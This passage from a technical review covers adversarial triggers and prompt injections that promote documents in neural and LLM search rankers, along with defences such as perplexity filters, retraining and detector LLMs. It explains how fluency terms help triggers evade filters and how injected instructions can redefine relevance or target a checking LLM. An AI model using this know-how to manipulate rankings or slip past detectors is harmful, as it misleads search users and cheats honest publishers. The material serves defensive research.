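Even a low false-positive rate matters because triggers are presumably rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages contained a trigger, and a filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 790 passages with triggers and 88,000 without. A search engine could hardly delete pages on that evidence, but it could use the flags to decide which pages to check more carefully.

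Perplexity filters can also miss clumsy triggers that repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on PAT that language models tend to assign low perplexity to repeated tokens. For example, if the first of ten repeated tokens has a loss of 10 nats and each of the others has a loss of 1, the perplexity is 6.7, lower than that of normal prose. The strongest prompt-word injection against monoT5 was "relevant:" five times in a row, so a perplexity filter might rate it as unusually fluent.

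### PAT: fluency and continuity

An attacker can include perplexity, which the filter measures, in the search for triggers. If this lowered the surprise of the five trigger tokens from 10 nats each to 5, the perplexity of the ten-token window in the example would fall from 665 to 55.

PAT, the search that Liu and colleagues ran on a surrogate BERT ranker, builds a six-word trigger one word at a time. Let $t_w$ be the trigger so far with the candidate word $w$ added. For query $q$ and passage $p$, PAT looks for

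$$\max_{w}\;\; s(q, t_w) + \lambda_1 \ln P_g(t_w) + \lambda_2 f_{\text{nsp}}(p, t_w)$$

The term $s$ is the surrogate's relevance score, and $P_g$ is the probability that a language model gives to the trigger. The last term rewards a trigger that seems to belong with the passage. It comes from next-sentence prediction, a BERT pre-training task in which the model judges whether one piece of text follows another. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.8. Each extra nat of surprise therefore cancels 0.1 points of relevance score, and a trigger that fits the passage perfectly scores up to 0.8 points more than one that does not fit at all.

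In their example, the query asks what type of eruption "pavolf" (a misspelling of Pavlof, an Alaskan volcano) has, and the target is a passage about the French and Indian War, ranked 998th.

| Version of PAT | Trigger | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | "is known as torvolf" | 65 |
| No language-model term | "type known as torvolf" | 6 |
| No next-sentence term | "this type occurs two convolf" | 123 |
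| Neither term | "this type known protovolf" | 14 |

All four triggers contain an invented word that ends like the query's misspelling. Even the full version is fluent only compared with other adversarial text, and it is useless for any other query.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the perplexity of their triggers under GPT-2. Without the two terms, the triggers' perplexities were clearly separate from those of real passages. With them, the distributions overlapped considerably, so a threshold strict enough to catch most triggers would also reject many real passages. They don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which would show how much protection such a filter still gives.

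### StealthRank and RAF: fluent text for LLM rerankers

Two searches from 2025 adapt the idea to LLMs that rank short lists of products. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, minimise a sum of three penalties, which they call energies:

$$E = 50\,E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{fluency}} + 5\,E_{\text{words}}$$

$E_{\text{rank}}$ is the surprise of the answer the attacker wants, such as one that begins with the target product at number one. $E_{\text{fluency}}$ measures how far the added text departs from what the language model would itself write next. $E_{\text{words}}$ discourages promotional words such as "recommend" and "top choice", which a simple word filter would catch. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward those words, but the results show that the term works as a penalty.)

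RAF, by Xing and colleagues, picks one token at a time and weighs two losses:

$$L(x) = 40\,L_{\text{target}}(x) + w\,L_{\text{read}}(x), \qquad w = 2\cdot\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the average surprise of the tokens in the desired answer, and $L_{\text{read}}$ is the surprise of the candidate token $x$ after the product description and the tokens already chosen. $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when many continuations are plausible, and $H_{\max}$ is its maximum, 11.8 nats for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The weight on readability drops from 1.8 when the next token is fairly predictable ($H = 1$) to 1.0 at $H = 6$. The search therefore concentrates promotion in places where an unexpected word is less noticeable.

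Optimizing triggers for readability can backfire. Xing and colleagues describe a camera listing where the model gave a few next words such high probability that readability outweighed the ranking objective, and RAF added a fluent list of uses for the camera that didn't affect its rank.

Both methods build a separate text for each target product, so neither produces a universal trigger. Their published perplexities also measure different things.

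| Method | Perplexity of its text | Perplexity of STS text in the same study | What the study scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 51 to 110 | About 1,700 to 196,000 | The added text alone |
| RAF | 10.7 to 28.6 | 26 to 240 | The product description plus the added text |

STS, the search based on greedy coordinate gradient, has no fluency term. Xing and colleagues report much lower perplexities for it than Tang and colleagues do. Dilution can explain much of the gap, because scoring a trigger together with a fluent product description lowers the perplexity. For Llama 3.1, Tang and colleagues give the STS text a perplexity of 2,449, or 7.8 nats per token. Thirty such tokens after a 50-token description at 3 nats per token would have a joint perplexity of about 120, and Xing and colleagues report 92 to 151, depending on the product category. Comparing RAF's 10.7 with StealthRank's 51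 would therefore be misleading, because the two figures come from different studies. However, RAF also had the lower perplexity in all twelve settings when Xing and colleagues measured both methods the same way.

The two studies disagree about how well StealthRank works. Tang and colleagues report average ranks between 1.5 and 2.5 for the promoted product in lists of ten, while Xing and colleagues found 4.3 to 7.3. Xing and colleagues point to the fixed position of the target in earlier tests, but Tang and colleagues write that they placed it at random positions, so the order alone can't explain the gap. Another possible cause is that StealthRank optimises a continuous mixture and later converts it to tokens. For one book, Xing and colleagues found that the text at step 299 put the product first, while the more heavily optimised text at step 999 put it ninth and was harder to read.

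### The price of fluency

Each of these studies, and the topic-oriented attack, repeated its search without the terms that keep the text natural.

| Attack and target | Measure | With the terms | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, BERT-Large | Average gain, of 1,000 ranks | 417 | 585 |
| PAT, MiniLM | Average gain, of 1,000 ranks | 373 | 557 |
| Topic-oriented, MS MARCO | Average gain, of 100 ranks | 36.7 | 39.2 |
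| Topic-oriented, ClueWeb09 | Average gain, of 100 ranks | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| StealthRank, Llama 3.1, coffee machines | Average rank, lower is better | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| RAF, Llama 3.1 | Average rank, lower is better | 3.69 | 5.01 |

PAT gave up the most, about 30% of its average gain. The introduction to the PAT paper reports that the triggers lift nearly 40% of the target passages into the top 100, but only versions with at least one term removed came close to that. Full PAT reached 25.8% on the surrogate, and 21.6% and 15.2% on the actual targets.

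The language-model and next-sentence terms weakened the topic-oriented attack much less on MS MARCO. Dropping them raised the share of documents that rose for every query in their group from 48.6% to 55.8%, but the average gain grew by only 2.5 places. The two attacks differ in the number of queries, the length of the list, the search method and the weights on these terms. The topic-oriented attack put 0.8 on the language model and 0.1 on next-sentence prediction, while PAT did the reverse. In PAT's own tests on MiniLM, removing only the next-sentence term raised the average gain from 373 to 569, while removing only the language-model term raised it to 471. Requiring a trigger to fit the passage may reduce the gain more than requiring it to sound fluent, and PAT gave more weight to fit.

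For the two LLM attacks, the natural version ranked better. Xing and colleagues explain that without the readability loss, RAF's shortlist of candidate tokens changed so much from step to step that the search struggled to converge. Fluency alone did not help, since a version of RAF that optimised only readability left the product at an average rank of 5.81, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected without an attack. The readability loss therefore seems to have improved the ranking mainly by helping the search converge.

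The StealthRank difference is within the variation between runs, but the test does show a trade-off between fluency and avoiding banned promotional words. Raising the weight on fluency gave the best average rank (1.1) and the lowest perplexity (59), but 88% of the texts then contained such words, compared with 6% for the standard version. Sales language is fluent and also raises rankings, so an attacker who only has to pass a perplexity filter loses little in ranking.

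### Spam filters, grammar checkers and human readers

Liu and colleagues also ran PAT's output through a spam detector that uses word statistics, rather than perplexity, to compare a page with the query. They tested 50 samples from PAT and 50 from a baseline that copies the query to the front of the passage.

| Detector setting | Query copy flagged | PAT flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient (0.30) | 28% | 4% |
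| 0.20 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% |
| Strictest (0.10) | 98% | 86% |

PAT triggers escaped the filter more often at every setting, though the strictest setting caught most of them. That setting would be a useful defence only if it spared ordinary text, and the table has no results for unaltered passages.

The topic-oriented attack was tested against the same kind of detector, with lower thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the detector flagged 80% of pages stuffed with random query words, 46% of those with PAT triggers and 38% of those with the trained policy's triggers. Without its naturalness terms, the trained policy's rate rose to 55%. Again, no rate is reported for clean pages.

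Grammar checkers separated the methods less clearly. For the topic-oriented attack, Grammarly found 56 problems in the original pages, 63 with the trained policy's triggers added, 65 with PAT's and 85 with random query words. Web pages contain many errors, so a few more are weak evidence of an attack. In the PAT study, Song and colleagues' relaxed search with a fluency constraint produced triggers with fewer problems than PAT's (88 against 98), but they raised passages by far fewer places on average (154 against 373 on MiniLM).

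Human readers gave the most informative results. In both studies, three annotators read 50 samples per method, judged whether each altered text looked normal, and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Text that the annotators read | PAT study: looked normal | PAT study: fluency | Topic-oriented study: looked normal | Topic-oriented study: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | not reported | not reported | 89% | 4.68 |
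| With query words added | 10% | 4.78 | 5% | 2.35 |
| With a PAT trigger | 70% | 4.35 | 73% | 3.85 |
| With the trained policy's trigger | not tested | not tested | 82% | 4.21 |
| With a trigger from the same study's own method, no naturalness terms | 12% | 2.68 | 14% | 2.89 |

In the PAT study, complete queries received the highest fluency score, but annotators accepted only 10% of the passages that contained one. A sentence that reads well on its own still looks out of place if it is about something else. The result was similar for PAT without the next-sentence term, which scored 3.62 for fluency, but only 14% of its passages looked normal. A low perplexity score for the added words alone is therefore poor evidence that people will overlook them.

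The trained policy's 82% is close to the 89% for unaltered pages, and with 50 samples the seven-point gap could easily be chance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and they suspected about one in nine of the unaltered pages.

Xing and colleagues instead showed people anonymous pairs of texts from RAF and StealthRank. Participants found RAF's texts more fluent, more persuasive and less obviously manipulative. The comparison included no genuine product descriptions, so it doesn't show whether either attack's texts would pass as real.

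### Sentences written by a language model

A newer approach uses an LLM, which writes natural prose without a separate fluency penalty. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which Tang and colleagues compared with StealthRank, an LLM drafts many injections and refines the promising ones. Its texts had a perplexity of 13 to 35, lower than StealthRank's in every setting. But 50% to 76% of them contained promotional phrases from the banned list, so a word filter would catch more of them than a perplexity filter. Such a list can also flag wording that is ordinary on a book page, such as "recommended for ages thirteen and up" in RAF's text for one book.

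In the training data for Bigdeli and colleagues' attack, inserting a well-chosen sentence changed the fluency of passages only slightly. They scored each passage with GPT-2 and a model that rates how well formed text is from 0 to 1, before and after inserting an LLM-written sentence they had chosen for its effect on the rank.

| Target passages | Perplexity before and after | Acceptability before and after | Reached the top ten |
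|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ranking | 37.3 to 42.4 | 0.78 to 0.77 | 62% |
| Near the bottom of 1,000 | 51.4 to 67.4 | 0.72 to 0.72 | 29% |

On average, the altered passages from the middle of the ranking were more fluent than the untouched passages from the bottom, so no single perplexity threshold can separate both groups of edited passages from clean text. Perplexity probably rose more for the bottom-ranked passages because their subject is usually far from the query, which makes a sentence that answers the query more surprising.

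Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *EMPRA*, shift the vectors of a document's sentences towards the query, turn the shifted vectors back into text, and add that text to the document. They report that the results have low perplexity, that people and automated detectors fail to notice them, and that almost 96% of MS MARCO documents from ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten. In a later test of the same method by Bigdeli and colleagues, including three of the *EMPRA* researchers, only 43.5% of documents from those ranks did. The two set-ups must differ in some way that matters, and one strong result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work elsewhere.

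PAT also did worse in the later tests. On the 2019 TREC queries, it raised passages from the bottom of the list by an average of 110 places, compared with 373 in the original study, although both studies apparently attacked the same MiniLM ranker. The results may differ because one team's surrogate copied the target better than the other's. The adapted version of Wang and colleagues' BERT attack, which has no fluency constraint, raised the same passages by 848 places. It also added about twice as many tokens as PAT, so the fluency constraint explains only part of the difference between the two attacks.

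### Can one fluent phrase work on every page?

Each of these fluent texts is built for a particular target, and none of these results measures how much of its ranking gain a universal trigger would lose if it also had to be fluent.

The formulas suggest that fluency and universality conflict less than one might expect. When a trigger opens the document, a language model assigns it the same probability whatever text follows. A search for universal triggers could therefore include PAT's language-model term without averaging it over documents. The next-sentence term, however, depends on the passage. A sentence about earthquakes fits a geology page but not a page about tax. A universal trigger could therefore pass a perplexity filter and still fail with human readers, as the copied queries did.

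The simple vocabulary model from the discussion of why triggers exist gives a rough estimate of how much fluency weakens a trigger. In that model, the best of BERT's 30,000 tokens lies about four standard deviations above the mean. If fluency leaves only 100 plausible tokens at each position, the best of them lies about 2.5 above the mean, so five positions would yield about 12.5 standard deviations instead of 20. Real tokens don't act independently, so the model supports only the qualitative conclusion that a fluent universal trigger should exist but be weaker than an unconstrained one.

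Parry and colleagues' experiments suggest a somewhat larger loss for monoT5, since relevance words hidden in natural sentences covered about 6% of the possible distance, compared with 13% for the bare label. For LLM rerankers, by contrast, the hand-written instruction that redefines relevance is already grammatical English, and it worked nearly every time on several models. However, any reader, and sometimes the ranker itself, can recognise from its meaning that it is an attempt at manipulation.

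Xing and colleagues noticed a failure of RAF in which texts for different products sometimes converged on the same stock descriptions. An espresso machine and a cappuccino maker, for example, both ended up with "stainless steel body" and "user-friendly interface". They say each phrase helps promote the product. This is the closest evidence that a search can find phrases that are both fluent and general. However, the phrases are natural for any kitchen appliance, so they are closer to topic-oriented triggers than to universal ones, and nobody tested them on unrelated topics such as hotels or tax advice.

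Fluent text may also transfer better between models. RAF texts optimised on Llama 3.1 gave camera listings an average rank of 3.37 on that model and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other open models. Xing and colleagues credit the natural wording, since text that is persuasive to one model should also be persuasive to another. The average rank on the much larger GPT-5.1 was 5.76, no better than chance in a list of ten, although they describe the attack as partly effective on that model.

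Reusing a fluent trigger phrase can expose it even when a perplexity filter misses it. Xing and colleagues point out that a defender could search a catalogue for phrases that recur across unrelated listings. The more pages an attacker promotes with one phrase, the easier it is to find this way, whereas a separate sentence for every page leaves no repeated wording to find. Legitimate boilerplate such as cookie notices and delivery terms also recurs, so the defender would still have to decide which repeated phrases should affect the rank.

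## Retraining, score checks and lexical evidence as defences

A universal trigger should be easier to defend against than other triggers. The phrase is the same on every page, so a search engine can add it to a blocklist. It should also raise a page's score even for unrelated queries, which the search engine can check for.

### Listing known phrases

A search engine has its ranker's weights, which most attackers lack, so it can run a gradient search for the strongest trigger phrases and ignore them when scoring documents.

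Ignoring trigger phrases works best when legitimate pages rarely contain them, as with "relevant:" five times in a row. It works less well for "important" or "information:", which also moved passages a long way in the rankings of some versions of monoT5. Ignoring those words everywhere would change the scores of many legitimate pages.

The list would also never be complete, because many different triggers probably work about equally well, and an attacker whose phrase stops working can look for another.

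### Scoring a page against unrelated queries

A search engine can also check for trigger phrases it doesn't know. It picks perhaps 20 queries on unrelated subjects, keeps them secret and scores every page for each one. In the simple model that splits a score into a match and a bonus, a page's match should be low for nearly all of these queries, so a high average score suggests a large bonus.

Suppose ordinary pages have average log-odds of −6 on these queries, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trigger that adds 2 moves an average page to −4, which is four standard deviations above the mean. The check should use log-odds rather than probability, which rises only from 0.002 to 0.018.

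Encyclopedic pages may also score high, since rankers seem to favour their style. A second step could delete five words at a time from a suspicious page and score it again. Deleting ordinary words should barely change the page's scores for unrelated queries, while deleting a trigger should lower most of them.

For MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, the first step would take 176 million model runs, but each passage would need checking only once. The second step would take about 800 runs for a 200-word page, so it suits only the few pages that the first step flags.

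Listwise rankers produce no scores, but the search engine could run a similar test by placing the page among nine random pages, shuffling them and asking for a ranking on an unrelated query. An ordinary page would come first in three such lists in a row about once in 1,000 tries, while a page with a successful injected instruction would do so nearly every time.

These checks follow from the definition of a universal trigger, and their real error rates are unknown. They could fail if a trigger helps only pages that already partly match the query. When searching for a trigger, an attacker could also penalise phrases that raise scores on unrelated queries. The resulting phrase would no longer be universal, but a company selling flea treatments only needs it to work for searches about fleas. The checks would therefore push attackers towards topic-oriented triggers, which they can't detect.

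### Retraining on pages that rose suddenly

In their study of topic-oriented triggers, Liu and colleagues also attacked a ranker that kept learning. In each of four rounds, they treated documents that had risen more than 20 places as abnormal, added them to the non-relevant training examples and continued training the ranker. The attacker updated the surrogate model and most of the attacks, but not the query-word stuffing. The table shows the average number of places gained, out of 100.

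| Attack | MS MARCO, fixed ranker | MS MARCO, after four rounds | ClueWeb09, fixed ranker | ClueWeb09, after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 36.7 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 10.8 |
| Random words from the group's queries | 32.6 | 7.2 | 23.6 | 5.9 |
| PAT | 21.6 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| HotFlip | 8.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

On MS MARCO, stuffing lost 78% of its gain and the trained policy lost 53%. The share of documents that the policy lifted into the top ten fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The policy still gained 34.2 places when the ranker was instead updated with newly added documents, so further training alone doesn't explain the drop.

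Retraining should weaken a fixed universal phrase at least as much as it weakens stuffing, because the phrase would appear in many non-relevant training examples and few relevant ones. The ranker could then learn to give the phrase a negative weight, but that would also demote honest pages that contain the same words.

Liu and colleagues don't report how well the retrained ranker orders ordinary documents, so it is unknown whether this defence makes ordinary rankings worse. The rule of 20 places could also penalise a publisher who rewrote a poor page and deserved to rise. It would miss a page that contained the trigger when first published, since that page has no earlier rank to compare.

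### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own ranker before real attacks appear and train it on the altered documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, tested this against an attack that promotes a passage by replacing important words with synonyms.

Their method trains on two losses at once:

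$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled data, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises any change in the order of the candidates after an attack. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5. In one version, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{j}\ln\frac{e^{s'_j}}{\sum_{k\ge j}e^{s'_k}}$$

where $s'_j$ is the score, after the attack, of the passage that ranked $j$th before it. With two passages, this is the RankNet loss, with the original order taking the place of the labels, so it rises when an attack lifts the lower passage towards or past the other. The loss needs no relevance labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled passages.

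For each of 1,000 queries, the researchers attacked nine passages taken from ranks 11 to 100. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for a BERT reranker and, for comparison, BM25.

| Ranker | Clean text | After the attack | Attacked passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| BERT, random synonyms added to the training data | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
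| BERT, ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| BERT, perturbation-invariant training (best of three versions against the attack) | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| BERT with CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9% (measured differently) |
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 56.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered the clean score by about 2%, while the perturbation-invariant method slightly improved it. The researchers credit the unlabelled passages for the better balance. CertDR, an earlier defence that averages scores over versions of a document with random synonym substitutions, ranked clean text about as badly as undefended BERT ranked attacked text.

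The results cover only synonym substitution, and the researchers leave other attacks to future work. The same loss could be used with triggers, by inserting a universal phrase into random passages and penalising any change in order. Altering the passages would take less work, because one universal phrase can be used for all the training queries, whereas the synonym attack had to alter ten passages separately for each of 100,000 queries. Developers would still have to search for new phrases as the ranker changed, because otherwise it might learn to ignore only the first one.

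### Hiding random words

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to guarantee that a ranker withstands small changes to documents. It hides random words in many copies of a document, has the ranker compare each copy with a rival document, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has changed only a few words, most copies should have some of those words hidden. A ranker is certified for the top ten if no change of a given size can move a lower-ranked document into the top ten.

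They report that the method certifies more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. It loses 1% to 2% in ranking quality on clean MS MARCO data, compared with 3% to 5% for CertDR. The perturbation-invariant study found a loss of about 16% for CertDR, so the loss from such defences seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

Short universal triggers are hard to defend against by voting over randomly masked copies of a text. If each copy hides 30% of the words, all five words of a trigger stay visible in only 17% of copies, but at least one stays visible in 99.8%. A single added token can move a page a long way in a BERT ranking, so the vote helps only if the remaining words are too weak to change the comparison. The guarantee also covers only replaced words, not words added to the text.

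### A classifier that reads the page in pieces

The defences described so far change the ranker. In their study of injected advertising, Parry and colleagues instead added a second model to detect promotional text without using the query. They trained it on 15,000 text spans labelled for propaganda techniques, because they assumed they would not have access to the advertisements it needed to detect.

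The classifier reads the passage through a sliding window so that the surrounding text can't hide a promotional sentence. This made a large difference when the promotional sentence came right after the passage's key sentence.

| Source of the promotional sentence | Accuracy, whole passage | Accuracy, sliding window | Share of promotions caught, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected Wikipedia edits | 55% | 94% | 96% |
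| Llama 2 | 58% | 68% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 71% | 49% |

Half of the test passages contained no promotion, so guessing would give 50%. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier also flagged about 8% of clean passages.

The final score blends the ranker's score with the classifier's:

$$S_{\text{final}}(q,d) = \alpha\,S(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\max_{s\in d}\big(1 - P(\text{promotion}\mid s)\big)$$

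Here $s$ is a window of the document and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As printed, the formula's second term depends only on the cleanest window. If three windows have promotion probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.10, the second term is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, almost as high as for a clean passage. Taking the minimum over windows would give 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The defence did push promoted passages down, so the code may differ from the formula.

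Parry and colleagues tested the blend on lists that held 100 passages and an altered copy of each. When GPT-3.5's sentences were at the end of the copies, the blend raised nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.606 for monoT5, from 0.510 to 0.607 for ColBERT and from 0.471 to 0.567 for Contriever. The raised scores were still about 0.05 below the usual values. When the sentences were at the start, monoT5 gained only 0.019, because it already penalised the copies.

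The gains are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that maximised nDCG@10 for each position of the attacker's text, and a search engine wouldn't know that position in advance. For monoT5, the best $\alpha$ was 0.6 with the text at the end and 0.9 at the start.

The classifier's score depends only on the document, so it acts as a penalty that could cancel the boost from a universal trigger. But this classifier learned to recognise persuasive text, and triggers such as "earthquakes" and "childbirth" aren't persuasive. A classifier for triggers would need training pages that contain them, which the search engine's operator could generate by attacking its own ranker. It would also need testing inside a ranking system, since accurate detection doesn't guarantee good search results. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) provides a benchmark with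 separate tasks for detecting altered documents and for ranking.

### What BM25 can add

Parry and colleagues suggest that older search systems were less exposed to the weaknesses of any one model because they combined many signals. The simplest combination is a weighted average of the neural score and BM25. The study measured BM25 only on its own, so the effect of blending must be worked out from the formula for the average.

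Suppose an honest page has a neural score of 3 and a BM25 score, on a comparable scale, of 2. A rival page has a neural score of 2 and a BM25 score of 1, and a universal trigger raises its neural score to 3.5. The rival now ranks higher on the neural score alone. If the two scores are averaged, the honest page ranks higher, with 2.5 against the rival's 2.25.

A trigger barely lowers a page's BM25 score because it adds only a few words. Blending BM25 with the reranker's score helps because it halves the trigger's gain and counts the unmodified page's better word match. Giving BM25 this much weight would probably make ordinary results worse, since BM25 ranks much less accurately than a good reranker.

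Blending fails if the attacker also copies words from the query. If that lifts the rival's BM25 score to 3, the rival wins by 3.25 to 2.5. BM25 does not measure whether the matching words belong on the page. In the advertising study, it penalised unrelated text but raised passages by 5 places when the added text came from passages relevant to the query.

Attacks designed for other models can also work on BM25. In the synonym experiment, 56.4% of the passages altered to fool BERT also rose under BM25. Lexical evidence is therefore most useful against triggers that share no words with the query and least useful against topic-oriented ones. Retraining worked best against the query-word stuffing that BM25 rewards, so the two defences could complement each other.

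### Prompts that keep documents and instructions apart

Qian and colleagues argue that their injected instructions succeeded partly because the model failed to separate a document's text from the ranker's instructions. They recommend a protected channel for trusted instructions, fine-tuning on examples of the attacks, and detectors that look for manipulative intent, but they did not measure how well any of these defences work.

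Some rankers already partly separate passages from the ranking request. The listwise prompt in *Can It Reach the Generator?* puts each passage in its own user message, follows it with a scripted assistant acknowledgement and repeats the ranking request at the end. The injected redefinition of relevance still worked against this prompt. The passages and the ranking request both have the user role, so the format doesn't mark the passages as less trustworthy. Without a test of the same attack on a single-message prompt, it is unclear whether the separate messages helped at all.

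Changing the labels in the prompt could stop task replacement. An attack that relies on the labels A and B would fail if the ranker used random codes that changed with every query. Attacks that redefine relevance would probably still work.

After full training, monoT5 ranks almost as well with other label words, so it could use a private pair. But the trigger "information:" promoted passages even though it contains no word from the prompt, so hiding the labels would leave at least some triggers working.

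The evidence for choosing a different model is stronger. Yin and colleagues found that the encoder-decoder Flan-T5 models kept their ranking quality when every non-relevant candidate contained an injected instruction. But these models rank less accurately than the best LLMs, and short optimised phrases can still raise the grades they give.

### Checking each document with another LLM

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a defence for LLM rankers. The defence targets persuasive text by having an LLM score each candidate for five devices, such as fake scarcity and attacks on named competitors. Two simpler checks test for strange strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves flagged candidates to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that a seller can appeal.

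They tested it on 1,152 optimised texts in lists of ten products or web passages. It caught 89.6% of the texts that imitate a reasoned comparison and 96.2% of those that imitate customer reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. Detection was weaker on web passages (50% and 77%) than on Amazon products.

The researchers also compared the detector with paraphrasing or shortening every candidate on 120 queries. These methods blocked a similar share of attacks but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

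This defence would probably miss a short universal trigger. Five unrelated nouns make no argument, so the persuasion score would be low. The check for strange strings measures perplexity in ten-token windows, and the researchers set its threshold at 20,000 to avoid false alarms. A window of ordinary prose containing five trigger tokens, as in the earlier example, has a perplexity of only about 665.

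An attacker could also inject instructions aimed at the LLM that checks the documents, because it reads the same text as the ranker.
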